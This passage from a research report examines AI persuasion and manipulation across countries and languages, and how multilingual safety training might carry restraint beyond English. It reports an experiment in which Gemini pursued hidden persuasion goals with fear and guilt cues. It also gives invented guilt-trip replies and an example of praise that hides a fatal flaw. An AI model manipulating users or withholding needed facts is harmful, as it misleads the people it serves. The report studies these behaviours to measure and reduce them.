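Participants first rated their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three conditions. In the explicit steering condition, Gemini 3 Pro had a hidden instruction to win the participant over to one side using manipulative cues. In the non-explicit steering condition, it had the same kind of hidden goal but no instruction to use the cues. Its prompt also prohibited inventing misinformation or deceiving the participant. People in both groups chatted with it for at least five exchanges. The third group had no chatbot and instead turned over cards whose arguments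 favoured one side. The non-explicit condition is the closest to the meal-planning app, whose owner wants to keep the subscriber but needn't tell the chatbot how.

Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and made choices that seemed to have real consequences. On policy, they could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a campaign group. On finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and could then stake an extra bonus on their choice. On health, they chose between two food supplements and could give up some of their bonus for a trial supply. The researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, and debriefed everyone at the end.

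The table combines the three countries and gives percentages of the people in each condition, calculated from the counts in the paper's appendix. "Changed sides" covers only people who initially opposed the side that the chatbot or the cards favoured.

| Outcome | Cards | Gemini, hidden goal only | Gemini, told to use cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31 | 46 | 49 |
| Policy: signed the petition | 34 | 39 | 40 |
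| Policy: donated | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| Finance: changed sides | 35 | 62 | 65 |
| Finance: staked the bonus | 52 | 60 | 62 |
| Health: changed sides | 46 | 41 | 55 |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10 | 10 | 11 |

Gemini did best on finance. On health, only the version instructed to use cues changed significantly more minds than the cards. Neither version significantly raised policy donations or payments for a supplement. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safeguards on health topics made it stick closely to its instructions. Participants did find it more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they took the form of reviews by other users.

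An LLM judge counted manipulative cues in the policy conversations, the only conversations on which the team had validated it. With explicit steering, 30.3 per cent of Gemini's responses contained at least one cue, compared with 8.8 per cent with the hidden goal alone. The most frequent cues were appeals to fear, othering and maligning, and appeals to guilt. The judge was unreliable on borderline cases, so the gap between the two rates is more trustworthy than either rate on its own.

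The researchers also simulated policy conversations, with a language model playing the participant. In these, Gemini used manipulative cues in 64.5 per cent of its responses when explicitly steered to do so, and in 22.3 per cent when given only a hidden goal. A version that had no side to argue and just helped the simulated participant decide used them in 1.9 per cent. A hidden goal may therefore be enough to make a model more manipulative, even if nobody tells it to manipulate.

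The extra cues had little effect on what people did. On policy, Gemini used cues more than three times as often when told to, yet none of the four outcomes differed significantly between the two versions. Across all three subjects, the two versions differed significantly on three of the 12 outcomes. Much of what Gemini achieved on policy may therefore have come from ordinary argument or from interactive conversation.

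In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) describes the work for Google DeepMind as a simulation of misuse and warns that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it. Gemini was told which side to argue in both chatbot conditions, so the experiment did not measure how well its training restrains it with ordinary users in any of the three countries.

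### What the Indian results can show

Akbulut and colleagues compared the countries on four outcomes in each subject: strengthening an existing opinion, changing sides, committing in principle (such as by signing a petition) and committing money. India differed significantly from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. The UK and the US differed significantly from each other in only five of the 12 comparisons reported in the appendix.

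On health and policy, Indian participants were more likely to make both kinds of commitment, although they strengthened their opinions less. Americans were more likely than the British to strengthen their opinions on policy and to donate.

Akbulut and colleagues sensibly conclude that findings from one country may not hold in another, but their tests do not show that Gemini influenced Indians differently. The tests pool participants from all conditions in each country, apparently including those who only read cards. A difference between countries can therefore appear even if the chatbot has the same effect in both, as in this invented example with twice as many people in the chatbot groups as in the card group.

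| | Signed after cards | Signed after Gemini | Odds ratio for Gemini | Signed overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 20% | 25% | 1.33 | 23% |
| India | 50% | 57% | 1.33 | 55% |

The odds of signing are the number of people who sign divided by the number who don't, and the odds ratio is the odds after talking to Gemini divided by the odds after seeing cards. Here Indians sign far more petitions than people in the UK, whether they talk to Gemini or see cards, but the odds ratio is 1.33 in both countries. The test can also miss a real difference in persuasion. If signing rose from 20 to 35 per cent in the UK and stayed at 30 per cent in India, the overall rate would be 30 per cent in both, and the test would find no difference.

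A regression can separate the two effects:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \alpha + \beta\,\text{AI} + \gamma\,\text{India} + \delta\,(\text{AI}\times\text{India})$$

*P* is the probability that a participant signs. AI is 1 for people who talked to Gemini and 0 for people who read cards, and India is 1 for Indian participants and 0 for British ones. γ measures how Indian participants differ from British ones when there is no chatbot, and δ measures how much larger or smaller the chatbot's effect is on Indian participants. Persuasion works differently in the two countries only if δ is not zero. The published tests do not separate γ from δ.

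A moderate difference between countries (δ) would be hard to detect even with the right test, because each policy condition had about 340 Indian participants. By a rough calculation, one country's odds ratio for signing would have to be about 1.4 times the other's to stand out from chance, and the overall odds ratio for signing was only about 1.3.

Several factors that do not involve AI could explain the pattern of more commitment with less change of opinion. The petition always matched the participant's final opinion, so somebody who had agreed with it from the start could sign without being persuaded. An opinion counted as strengthened only if it moved at least halfway to the end of the scale, from 60 to 80 for example, and countries differ in how readily people give extreme answers to surveys. Some participants may also find it rude to refuse a researcher's request.

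The studies also differed between countries by design. Indians discussed farm subsidies, a national minimum wage and the status of gig workers. The British discussed high-speed rail and a tax on private schools, and the Americans discussed public broadcasting and work requirements for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Only police facial recognition appeared in two countries. Both Indian funds had larger potential gains and losses than the British and American ones. The policy bonus was $3, £3 or ₹180. At exchange rates ₹180 is worth about $2, but it buys more in India than $2 does in the US. For the finance task, the paper gives the Indian stake as ₹180 in one place and ₹60 in another. Adapting the tasks to each country made them more realistic, but it also means no single change explains the results.

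Akbulut and colleagues do not state which language the Indian sessions used, but it was probably English, because the arguments, petitions and fund descriptions they print for India are in English. Their Indian results are therefore about online crowd workers in India, and don't show how Gemini would treat a Hindi speaker in Hindi.

India would be a good place to test the effect of language. Researchers could randomly assign bilingual Indians to hold the same conversation in Hindi or English, and compare each version with cards in the same language. The country, topics, payments and study population would be the same, so an effect of language would show up as a difference between Hindi and English in how much more the chatbot persuades people than the cards do.

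### Voters in the US, Canada and Poland

In election experiments, the effect of AI persuasion also varied by country. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), chatbots argued for a leading candidate before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Among Americans in 2024, a chatbot for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters moved about ten points.

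The Canadian result is close to the Polish one and far from the American one, even though English is the main language of both Canada and the US, so language is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference. Americans had heard about Trump for years and may have been harder to persuade as a result, but a comparison of three elections cannot establish that.

According to Akbulut and colleagues' summary, the chatbots in these experiments persuaded voters by presenting relevant facts and evidence. Some of the chatbots' claims were inaccurate, but presenting correct facts is rational persuasion, so a large effect in Poland is not evidence of more manipulation there.

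Most other experiments on AI persuasion have studied Americans. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven experiments, with 17,422 participants, that compared language models with human persuaders. The difference in persuasiveness was close to zero (Hedges' *g* = 0.02, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.048 to 0.093). Someone who read a model's message would be more persuaded than someone who read a human's about 50.6 per cent of the time. Results varied widely between studies.

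Those experiments used models ranging from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the search for studies ended in May 2025. Akbulut and colleagues cite work that found newer models more persuasive than political consultants, so the average is a poor estimate of how persuasive current chatbots are.

The result from Hölbling and colleagues doesn't show whether AI persuasion differs between countries. They searched only for papers in English, and all seven studies recruited through online panels, mostly in the United States. They tested whether the model, the subject or the format of the conversation explained the variation, but they didn't test the participants' country and probably had too few participants from outside the US to do so. They warn against applying the result to people outside the US or the West.

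### Claude in 20 languages

A chatbot may also behave differently in different languages, whatever its users are like. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, measured this in 309,815 real conversations that involved subjective tasks, such as giving advice on a new job. The sample included about 5,000 conversations for each of three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) in each of the 20 languages most used on the company's website.

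An earlier Anthropic study had identified 3,307 values in Claude's responses, which the researchers grouped by hand into 339. Claude then marked whether each value appeared in each conversation. The researchers used the values that tended to appear together to define four axes, each running between two contrasting groups of values. They adjusted for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed, so that the results would not merely reflect different kinds of request.

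| Axis | Languages towards the first end | Languages towards the second end |
|---|---|---|
| Deference or caution | Arabic | English |
| Warmth or rigour | Hindi, Arabic | English, Russian |
| Depth or brevity | English | Arabic |
| Candour or execution | Dutch | Indonesian |

Warmth, rigour, candour and execution (a polished, confident answer) varied the most between languages. In Hindi and Arabic, Claude showed warmth through polite language, humour and praise for the person's ideas. In English and Russian, it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. *Pushback in a Haystack* also found heavy praise in Hindi replies.

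The four axes capture only 15 per cent of the variation in Claude's values. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 4.6, the warmest of the three models, was 0.17 standard deviations warmer than the average over all conversations. If warmth follows a bell curve, a typical conversation with Sonnet 4.6 is warmer than about 57 per cent of all conversations in the sample.

A reply can also move towards warmth either because the model adds praise or because it leaves out a correction. The warmth axis doesn't distinguish between the two, which matters for manipulation. In this simplified, invented scoring, each warm value adds a point and each rigorous value subtracts one.

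| Reply to the same request | Warm values | Rigorous values | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some praise, two corrections | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| More praise, two corrections | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Some praise, one correction | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The second and third replies are at the same point on the axis, but the third withholds something the user needed to know. Only its readers are worse informed than readers of the first.

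Claude also did the labelling, and it may not judge all languages alike. A polite reply in Hindi almost has to use respectful verb forms, which a grader might count as warmth.

Anthropic says it doesn't know what causes the differences or how much of the variation is desirable. It suggests that its training data may be spread too unevenly across languages for training in consistent values to work equally well in all of them, or that data in some languages may contain more of certain kinds of writing, such as professional documents. Under Claude's constitution, Claude should be warm, cautious and honest, but the constitution does not specify how these traits should vary by language.

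### Answering in Korean and answering as a Korean speaker

Real conversations in different languages come from different people, and statistical adjustment can only partly correct for those differences. Won and Hu avoided this problem in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) by giving models the same questions in every language. They took 600 requests for advice about colleagues, friends, partners and relatives from an English-language forum and tested eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, in 12 other languages.

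The researchers used two main methods for each language. In the first, they gave the model a translated question, the model answered in that language, and they translated the answer back into English. In the second, they asked the question in English and told the model to answer in English as if it were a native speaker of the other language. Many researchers use the second method as a shortcut because it needs no translation.

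The two methods produced different advice. One question was about a boyfriend who responds to every criticism with "I didn't mean to". When GPT-5.5 answered in Korean, it suggested telling him that the feedback was meant to help the relationship. When it answered in English as a native Korean speaker, it suggested demanding that he take responsibility and stop defending himself.

Across all the languages and models, the persona answers contained more words for friendliness and belonging and had a more positive tone. However, GPT-4o rated them, on a five-point scale, as less attentive to the other person's feelings and less concrete. They also gave less help with planning what to do. When the models had to choose a course of action, the persona made them favour confrontation more often and redirection, such as mediation or a change of approach, less often.

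The size of the difference varied by language. For example, the difference in attention to feelings and concreteness was smaller for Japanese, Korean and Chinese than for several European languages. A researcher who used the shortcut to compare languages could therefore find a difference between them that the shortcut had created, or miss a real one.

This is better evidence for an effect of language than the comparison of countries, because the dilemmas did not change. However, the translation back into English may have altered the tone, and Japanese questions kept less of their original meaning than Spanish ones (a similarity of 0.876 against 0.976 on the researchers' own measure). The dilemmas also came from an English-language forum, so some may seem odd to people elsewhere. Won and Hu caution that their results describe models, not real communities. Researchers would have to ask Koreans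 for their own advice on the dilemmas to find out which method comes closer to it.

In tests of manipulation, asking a model in English to act as a Korean speaker is no substitute for a conversation in Korean. The persona answers also show that friendly words and attention to a person don't always go together, which makes it harder to measure warmth by counting such words.

### When warmth becomes manipulation

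A warm style isn't manipulative in itself, because it can leave a person's reasoning intact. A doctor, for example, can be kind and still give a patient bad news. Where people consider blunt criticism an insult, warmth may even help them take it in, as the small Chinese sample in *Pushback in a Haystack* suggested.

Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions of its quality. Suppose the plan is for a tea shop whose rent would take 70 per cent of its expected sales. A Hindi reply could be warm and honest by praising the owner's ambition and then telling her about the rent. Another reply could offer the same praise but leave out the rent, so that she signs a lease she would have refused had she known.

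The second reply is more than bad advice, even though nobody meant to mislead her. The definition by El-Sayed and colleagues concerns what an output is likely to do, and praise that hides a fatal flaw misrepresents the plan. The case is harder if the model can't detect the problem with the rent in any language. Giving the model the same plan in Russian would help to tell the cases apart. If it mentions the rent in Russian but not in Hindi, it can detect the problem but fails to report it in Hindi.

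Warmth also becomes manipulative when it depends on obedience. The meal-planning chatbot might be friendly to the subscriber for months, then act hurt and cold when she asks to cancel. Its earlier friendliness then works as a guilt trip, even if no single message contains one. An operator could also use her trust to sell her something, for example by having the chatbot present a more expensive plan as a friend's recommendation. A fair check is whether the recommendation would still persuade her if she knew that the company had chosen it and that the chatbot was just as friendly to every customer.

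Deference has a more mixed effect. It can protect a subscriber from pressure, because a chatbot that respects her wishes will cancel when she first asks. But if she wrongly believes that her plan is free until March, a chatbot that also defers to that belief will let her be charged without warning. The greater deference that Anthropic found in Arabic could therefore mean less pressure on Arabic speakers, fewer warnings, or both.

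Researchers could settle some of this by repeatedly giving a model identical plans in Hindi and Russian. Bilingual readers would count the known flaws each reply mentioned, and other readers would estimate the plan's chance of success after reading the reply. If the Hindi replies mentioned as many flaws and left readers with equally accurate estimates, the extra warmth would be only a difference in politeness. If they mentioned fewer flaws, the warmth would be leaving Hindi speakers less informed. A count of the eight manipulative cues would probably miss this, because they include neither praise nor omission.

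## How can training carry restraint on manipulation into other languages?

Developers could translate English examples of fair and manipulative replies, train a model to copy its English behaviour in other languages, or pay native speakers to write new examples. Translating and copying have both made models refuse harmful requests more reliably outside English. But the studies of those methods measured refusal and general ability, not manipulation, and Li and colleagues' English-only training targeted toxicity. We can only infer how well any of these methods would stop a chatbot from pressuring a Hindi-speaking subscriber.

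### Translated preference pairs

The most direct method is to machine-translate English preference pairs and train on them with DPO. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) used this as a baseline in *MPO*, translating 100 English safety pairs into six other languages with Google Translate, for 700 pairs in all. Training Llama 3.1 8B on these pairs cut its average unsafe-response rate on MultiJail from 31.9 to 14.7 per cent. The rate in Bengali fell from 49.5 to 22.9 per cent, but the Swahili rate barely moved, from 37.8 to 37.1. On another test set, AdvBench-X, the Swahili rate did fall, from 48.6 to 18.2 per cent. Gemma 2 9B, which was safer to begin with, improved only from 11.0 to 10.6 per cent on MultiJail.

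Zhao and colleagues blame noisy translations. When they repeated the training with three translation models of increasing quality, the results of DPO and similar methods varied considerably. Adding more translated pairs eventually made some of these methods perform worse.

Training only in English can also make a model less safe. In *MULBERE*, Dunca, Sharma and colleagues (2025) used adversarial training, which disturbs a model's activations to draw out harmful answers and teaches it to refuse anyway. English-only training raised Llama 2 7B's unsafe-response rate from 4.7 to 7.0 per cent in English, from 4.5 to 6.1 in Spanish and from 5.5 to 6.9 in Mandarin, although it lowered the rate in Greek from 5.9 to 1.4. Adding harmful requests in five more languages brought the rate below 3 per cent in English, Spanish and Mandarin.

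That result came from a version that also trained on ordinary English conversations to preserve the model's general ability. With machine-translated conversations instead, the Mandarin rate was 5.7 per cent. Dunca and colleagues suspect the translations were poor. Their automatic grader was unreliable in Swahili and Amharic, so the near-zero rates they report for those languages mean little.

### MPO: matching the strong language's preference

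Zhao and colleagues' own method, Multilingual reward gaP Optimization (MPO), uses the same translated pairs but takes its target from English. They first measure how strongly a model prefers the safe reply, *y_w*, to the unsafe one, *y_l*:

$$RG = \frac{1}{|y_w|}\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\log \pi(y_l \mid x)$$

Here |*y*| is the number of tokens in a reply, so the reward gap, *RG*, compares the average log-probability per token of the two replies. For Llama 3.1, the gap was 1.58 in English and 0.05 in Swahili, and the model gave unsafe responses to 9 and 57 per cent of the 100 test questions in those languages. MPO trains the model to bring the gap in a target language *t* up to the gap in the dominant language *d*, usually English:

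$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\beta\,RG^{t} - RG^{d}\right)^2\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\left\lVert \mathbf{h}^{d} - \mathbf{h}^{d}_{\text{ref}} \right\rVert^2\right]$$

*RG^d* comes from a frozen copy of the original model, and β is a scaling constant. The last term protects the model's English by penalising changes in **h**^*d*, the model's activations at the end of the English prompt.

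Suppose that in English the model assigns an average log-probability of −1.0 per token to the honest reply to the meal-planning subscriber and −2.6 to the guilt trip, a gap of 1.6. In Hindi the figures are −1.8 and −1.9, a gap of 0.1. With β at 1, the first term of the loss is (0.1 − 1.6)², or 2.25. If training widens the Hindi gap to 1.4, the term falls to 0.04. But if the English gap had also been 0.1, the loss would have been zero from the start, and training would have changed nothing.

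MPO cut Llama 3.1's average rate on MultiJail from 31.9 to 6.0 per cent, and its rate in Swahili from 37.8 to 10.8. Gemma's average fell from 11.0 to 6.8, and both models did about as well as before on general tests. These gains depended on the quality of the English target. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the English gap with the Bengali one, Llama's average rose to 58.2 per cent. Using the English average, 1.58, as a single target for every pair brought little improvement.

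This dependence is a problem for manipulation. If a model refuses well in English but still uses guilt, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, MPO would copy the use of guilt into Hindi.

Zhao and colleagues justify copying from English by saying that safety guidelines are universal principles. They leave values that differ between cultures for future work, and some questions about manipulation involve such values.

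### Self-distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output of another, the teacher. In self-distillation, the same model plays both parts. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, gave the student a harmful question in, say, Bengali. The teacher received the Bengali question, its English version and an instruction to reason in English and answer in Bengali. Training then pushed the student to choose each token as the teacher would:

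$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\, \mathrm{KL}\Big(p_S(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\Big\|\, p_T(\cdot \mid x, x_{\text{en}}, C, y_{<t})\Big)\right]$$

Here *x* is the Bengali question, *x*_en is the English version, *C* is the instruction, *y*_{<*t*} is the part of the answer already written, and *T* is the answer's length in tokens. *p_S* and *p_T* are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to every possible next token. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart these two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they are identical.

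The weight *w_t* is large where the teacher is confident and the student gives the teacher's choice a low probability. Suppose the teacher's certainty about a token is 0.9. If the student gives the teacher's choice a probability of 0.1, the weight is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 before rescaling. If the student gives it 0.95, the weight is 0.045. This weighting suits refusal, where a few words such as "I cannot" determine whether the reply refuses. It would probably help less against a guilt trip that runs through a whole reply.

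Qin and colleagues trained on questions in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali and tested in ten languages. The table shows the percentage of unsafe responses on MultiJail and Llama's score on a multilingual knowledge test. The study counts incomprehensible answers as unsafe.

| Training | Qwen-3-8B, average | Qwen-3-8B, Swahili | Llama 3 8B, average | Llama 3 8B, Swahili | Llama 3 8B, knowledge |
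|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7 | 94.9 | 21.2 | 69.5 | 48.2 |
| DPO | 19.5 | 94.9 | 8.4 | 53.3 | 41.5 |
| MPO | 12.4 | 72.4 | 11.8 | 14.9 | 47.9 |
| Self-distillation, teacher writes the answers | 9.9 | 63.8 | 2.9 | 6.0 | 46.6 |
| Self-distillation, student writes the answers | 10.0 | 67.6 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 48.2 |

Self-distillation did best on average for both models. MPO did worse than DPO on Llama 3, and it raised Llama 3's rate in Bengali from 14.0 to 22.2 per cent even though Bengali was in the training data. GPT-4o graded the answers, and two other models gave consistent rankings of the methods.

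Qwen's clearest failure is in Swahili, which was not in the training data. DPO left its rate of unsafe or incomprehensible answers at 94.9 per cent, and self-distillation lowered it only to 63.8 per cent. Of that 63.8 per cent, 57.1 points were incomprehensible answers and 6.7 were unsafe ones. The model reasoned safely in English and then failed to write proper Swahili. Much of the 94.9 per cent was therefore probably incomprehensible too, which safety training cannot fix.

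Self-distillation also avoids the cost of generating training responses with another model. Qin and colleagues estimate that using GPT-4o for this would cost $1,200 for the preference methods, including MPO, and $650 for ordinary fine-tuning on safe answers. Self-distillation still needs computing time and good translations of the questions.

This method doesn't require translating examples of manipulation, such as guilt trips. Native speakers could write the customers' messages, and the instruction could tell the teacher to check its reply for unfair pressure before answering. But the teacher would still judge pressure by what it had learned in English.

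### Training the parts that languages share

Two methods change only the parts of a model that seem to control refusal in several languages. *Who Transfers Safety?* finds these parts by switching off one neuron at a time and measuring how much the model's output changes. The researchers selected the neurons that mattered most for refusing 802 harmful requests, excluding those that mattered as much for 1,000 ordinary ones. They then trained only the neurons selected for English, under 0.6 per cent of the model's parameters, on the 802 requests paired with safe refusals, in English and in translation.

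Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, look for pathways, meaning pairs of safety neurons in neighbouring layers that are active together or affect each other. They train only the neurons on the English pathways, under 1 per cent of the parameters. They report these unsafe-response rates on MultiJail, averaged over English, Chinese, Korean, Bengali and Swahili.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
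|---|---|---|
| None | 34.9% | 12.3% |
| DPO | 17.1% | 11.5% |
| MPO | 6.2% | 7.4% |
| Shared neurons | 5.3% | 3.3% |
| Shared pathways | 4.6% | 2.3% |

The ranking of the best methods is uncertain. MultiJail has 315 prompts per language, so the neuron and pathway methods differ by about 11 answers out of 1,575 for Llama. The papers also report different starting points. Llama 3.1 begins at 49.5 per cent in Bengali in Zhao and colleagues' paper but at 65.7 per cent in *Who Transfers Safety?*, a larger gap than most of those between methods.

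Both methods also helped in languages left out of the training. Miao and colleagues held out Bengali, Korean, Afrikaans, Hungarian and Nepali one at a time, and Gemma's average rate in the held-out language fell from 10.1 to 3.9 per cent. Training only selected neurons also protected general ability. In *Who Transfers Safety?*, training all of Gemma's parameters cut its score on a knowledge test from 79.0 to 12.9, while the model scored 79.4 after training on only the selected neurons.

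The translated examples were essential, however. Training on English examples alone raised Gemma's unsafe-response rate on MultiJail from 10.9 to 23.5 per cent, though it lowered Llama's from 31.5 to 11.0. It is therefore risky to assume that English training against manipulation would carry over to other languages.

To apply either method to manipulation, researchers would have to find neurons that are active when a model writes a guilt trip but not when it writes an honest appeal. They might not find a small set, since manipulation depends more on context than refusal does. *Who Transfers Safety?* also warns that its reliance on English neurons risks "enforcing anglocentric safety norms on diverse cultures".

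### When a model copies half-refusals

Another possibility is to train a model to copy a stronger one. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes an attempt to do this for refusal. Lemofouet and colleagues gave about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages to o1-mini, an older OpenAI model, and trained open models to reproduce its answers, adjusting about 0.5 per cent of their parameters. They report that training on the unfiltered answers raised jailbreak success by up to 16.6 percentage points. The cause was ambiguous answers, called "boundary" refusals, and filtering these out reduced the harm.

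Manipulation probably has more of these borderline cases. A strong model might tell the subscriber that she is free to go, "though most people regret it". A smaller model trained on thousands of such answers may learn that mild pressure is acceptable. Filtering them out would require a grader who can recognise mild pressure in Hindi.

### Why translation suits refusal better

A refusal usually remains a refusal even when translated clumsily. If an English pair contrasts instructions for making a bomb with a refusal to give them, the Swahili version will normally do so too, so the label marking the better reply stays correct. Whether a reply is manipulative depends more on tone and custom, and translation can change both, so the label may no longer be correct.

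Take an invented preference pair for the subscriber who is wondering whether to cancel, and suppose that a program translates it into Persian.

| Reply | English wording | Effect in English | Possible effect in Persian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | "You've barely used it. Each use has cost you £36, so I'd cancel." | Frank and useful | A stranger scolds her for wasting money |
| Rejected | "You can't leave, we'd be heartbroken! Stay a month as our guest. After that it's £12 again, and if you still want to go, I'll cancel." | A guilt trip | A polite show of regard that states the price and lets her leave |

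Translation could make the preferred reply rude, because English has one word for "you" and the program might choose Persian's familiar form instead of the polite one. The rejected reply could stop being manipulative, because an Iranian customer may hear "heartbroken" and "our guest" as taarof, and she has the facts she needs to decline. Native speakers would have to judge whether she would hear them that way. If both changes happened, the translated pair would train the model to be rude and to avoid ordinary courtesy.

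Both DPO and MPO would train on the wrong label. MPO is less affected by awkward wording, but it would still train the Persian model to prefer the rude reply as strongly as the English model prefers the frank one.

Randomly reversed labels weaken what the model learns. Suppose a share *f* of similar pairs has its labels reversed, and nothing in the pairs shows which. Under the formula for labellers' choices that DPO assumes, training then converges to a score difference of ln((1 − *f*)/*f*) between the two replies. That difference is 2.9 with 5 per cent of labels reversed and 0.7 with a third reversed. If the errors instead fall mostly on pairs with courteous replies, the model can learn to avoid courtesy itself.

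Translated pairs about invented deadlines should keep their labels, since a false deadline deceives people in any language.

Researchers could measure how many labels change by translating 200 English pairs and asking native speakers, who have not seen the labels, which reply is fairer. If the speakers reversed 15 per cent of the labels, the margin of error would be about five percentage points either way.

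Some evidence from related fields favours local data over translated data. Native speakers in nine languages helped validate the data for CultureGuard, a harmful-content filter described by Lemofouet and colleagues. It did better on non-English tests than filters trained on translated English data. The developers of a filter for Singapore found that naively translated training data made it worse. In a study of Hindi preference data, 40,000 carefully filtered translations worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones, so quality can matter more than quantity. However, translating text into English before checking it for toxicity worked better than multilingual filters in most low-resource languages.

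### Native writers, written principles and local reviewers

Developers can pay native speakers to write and rate pairs that fit local customs. This method assumes that a community's shared expectations decide what counts as pressure. It needn't take a huge number of examples. Sadr and colleagues taught a small model much of taarof with 532 examples, and Zhao and colleagues used only 100 pairs per language for refusal, though manipulation probably needs more because it takes more forms. Where pairs are hard to collect, developers can train on single replies marked good or bad. Lemofouet and colleagues report that one study used this approach after ordinary fine-tuning and cut toxicity in Singlish, Singapore's local English, by 99 per cent.

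Raters of native pairs may approve a sales trick because it is common. Developers could reduce this risk by asking raters to imagine themselves as the customer, and by recording how often raters disagree instead of training only on the majority view.

Written principles can prevent this kind of drift. A developer might write that the model must not create a false belief and must accept a clear refusal. The model could then use those rules to compare pairs of its own replies in any language, without translated examples. This method assumes one fixed standard for everyone, which is appropriate for judging false urgency and false promises.

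This approach costs much less than hiring writers in dozens of languages, but it depends on the model judging hard cases well, and Google DeepMind's judge was unreliable on those even in English. An ethical instruction can also backfire, as one did in Fukui's Japanese simulations.

Local reviewers check the finished model. The Frontier Model Forum recommends using native-speaker experts, validating LLM judges separately for each language and reporting disagreement between raters, rather than relying on translated English tests or a single overall score. In one exercise it cites, more than 350 people from nine Asian countries elicited over 1,000 stereotypes from models in regional languages. A similar exercise could test for manipulative pressure instead of bias.

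Reviewers usually apply their community's expectations. To get closer to each customer's own standard, a company could tell real customers what the chatbot had been trying to achieve and ask whether they still thought the conversation was fair. No fixed set of training pairs can capture that standard, because two customers may want different things. Training can only teach the model to ask what someone wants and respect the answer.

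Principles and translated pairs are probably best for training against deception, and native pairs for training against appeals to guilt and social conformity. Local reviewers should check both, since a supposedly universal rule may produce rude replies.

### Testing English-only training

Repeating Li and colleagues' toxicity experiment with preference pairs about manipulation would show whether English training carries over. Adding a copy trained on translated pairs would also let researchers compare the two methods. The languages could be Spanish and Chinese (high-resource), Korean and Arabic (medium), and Bengali and Swahili (low). The researchers should choose an open model that writes acceptable text in all of them, which would rule out Qwen-3-8B. They would train four copies for each language with DPO.

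| Copy | Training data |
|---|---|
| Control | 1,000 English pairs unrelated to manipulation |
| English | 1,000 English pairs of fair and manipulative replies |
| Translated | The English manipulation pairs, plus machine translations of them |
| Native | The English manipulation pairs, plus 1,000 that native speakers wrote and rated |

Native speakers would write 600 opening messages in each test language, with fixed follow-ups so that every copy received the same customer messages. The chatbot would have a goal, such as keeping the subscriber, because Gemini rarely used manipulative cues in Akbulut and colleagues' simulations when it had no side to argue. Training each copy three times and testing each resulting version on 200 of the messages would show whether the result depends on one lucky run.

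Three native speakers would grade each conversation blind, answering three questions: whether anything in it was false or misleading, whether people in their community would consider it undue pressure, and whether they themselves would mind being persuaded that way. These questions match the fixed, shared and individual standards, so the results would show whether training works for one standard but not another. The graders would also mark rude and incomprehensible replies. A conversation would count as manipulative if at least two graders answered yes to the question being analysed.

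Conversations in English need only the control copy and the copy trained in English, so the test would produce 15,600 conversations and 46,800 gradings. At three minutes per grading, that is 2,340 hours of work. With 600 conversations per copy and language, a fall in manipulation from 30 to 20 per cent would have a margin of error of about plus or minus five points. If English training cut manipulation by 20 points in English and 10 in Swahili, the test would have a better than 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between those reductions, provided that repeated training runs gave similar results.

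The table shows possible results for one test language, with invented rates of manipulation in per cent.

| Control | English | Translated | Native | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 10 | 9 | English training is enough |
| 30 | 20 | 19 | 9 | English training carries over partly, and only native pairs fill the gap |
| 30 | 28 | 12 | 10 | English training does not carry over, but translated pairs work |
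| 30 | 29 | 28 | 27 | The model learns little restraint in this language from any of the data |
| 30 | 38 | 25 | 10 | English training backfires, and the developer should not release the model in this language without native data |

Gemma's result with English-only refusal training shows that the outcome in the last row is a real possibility. Before concluding from any of these rows that the training failed to carry over to other languages, the researchers would need to check that the English copy had improved in English. Two languages at each resource level are too few to establish a general rule, but if Bengali and Swahili gave opposite results, the amount of text could not fully explain the difference.

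### What developers promised in New Delhi

Leading AI developers and Indian companies have made a general promise to test their models in more languages. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced their New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments at the India AI Impact Summit on 19 February 2026 (ThePrint, *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*, 2026). One of the two commitments is to strengthen multilingual and contextual evaluations so that AI works across languages, cultures and everyday uses (The Statesman, *'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*, 2026).

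The commitments are voluntary, according to Fortune (2026). The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* says participants are expected to report progress through channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process, a reporting framework that grew out of the G7. *The Big Picture* gives a deadline only for the usage data, which companies are to publish by the next AI summit.

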